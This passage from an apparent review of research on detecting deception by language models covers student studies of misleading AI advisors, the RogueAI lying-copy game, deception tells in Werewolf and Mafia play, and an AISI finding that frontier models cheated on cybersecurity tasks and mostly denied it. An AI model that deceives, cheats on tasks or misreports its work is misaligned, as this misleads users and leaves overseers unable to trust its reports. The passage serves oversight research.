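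Being able to talk to the advisor didn't protect the students either. Across all groups, conversations persuaded 42% of them to accept the final false answer, while a one-line hint persuaded 17%. The students may not have questioned the advisor much, since conversations in the first experiment averaged only 1.2 minutes out of a possible five. Afterwards, students whose advisor had always been wrong thought it about equally likely that the advisor had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that it had instructions to mislead them (5.9).

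Comparing two models might make deception easier to spot. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game at an Italian science festival. Players investigated a fictional incident by asking each of two copies of GPT-4.1 up to four questions. They knew that one copy was allowed to lie, and they had to say which.

Players were right in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. Since they had to accuse one of the two copies each time, their hit rate was 56.6% and their false-alarm rate was 43.4%. For a choice between two, this corresponds to a d' of about 0.24, the same as the average for human lies in Bond and DePaulo's data. Asking more questions didn't help. Players who accused a copy directly were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't, though that gap could be due to chance.

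The deceptive copy did write differently from the truthful one. It hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%, and asked questions back three times as often. A formula based on four features of this kind identified it 75.6% of the time. But the formula was trained on labelled games with the same model and the same three stories, while the players had no examples to learn from. The deceptive copy was also free to tell the truth, so the formula identified its role, not its individual lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) gives the same warning about models playing Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles. It adds that researchers can't say the signs are specific to machines without human players for comparison.

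*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared language models with people in Mafia, a similar game. A detection program identified the secret players less often in games between language models than in games between people, though it beat chance in both. Some signs of deception therefore exist, but a supervisor who learned to distrust hedging would be poorly prepared for the models in Wen's experiment, which gave confident, well-organised arguments for their wrong answers.

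### Judging with evidence

People are better at catching a model's false statements when they can compare its answer with something outside it. Palod and colleagues cite research in which sources or self-contradictions in an answer reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. References help mainly if people open them, because invented references also increase trust.

Comparing answers can also expose an error, because if a model gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may repeat the same mistake. In the festival game, most players put similar questions to both copies, but this didn't make them significantly more accurate. Asking about details of the case didn't significantly help either, perhaps because both copies knew them. The players had no evidence to hold back, unlike the police trainees who questioned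 suspects.

The record of what an AI system did may give a supervisor similar evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five advanced models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI looked for cheating with an automated monitor, which it tested against examples that people had identified. It warns that the monitor may have missed some cases. Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

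Running a program is one of the most direct ways to check it, but the result depends on how thoroughly the reviewer tests it. The students in Wen's study usually wrote only two or three simple tests, while APPS, the collection the problems came from, averages 34 per problem. A program that gives the wrong result for one input in ten would pass three randomly chosen tests about 73% of the time, but it would pass 34 only about 3% of the time. The students had ten minutes per program, and a reviewer with more time, or with tests prepared in advance, could catch many of the errors they missed.
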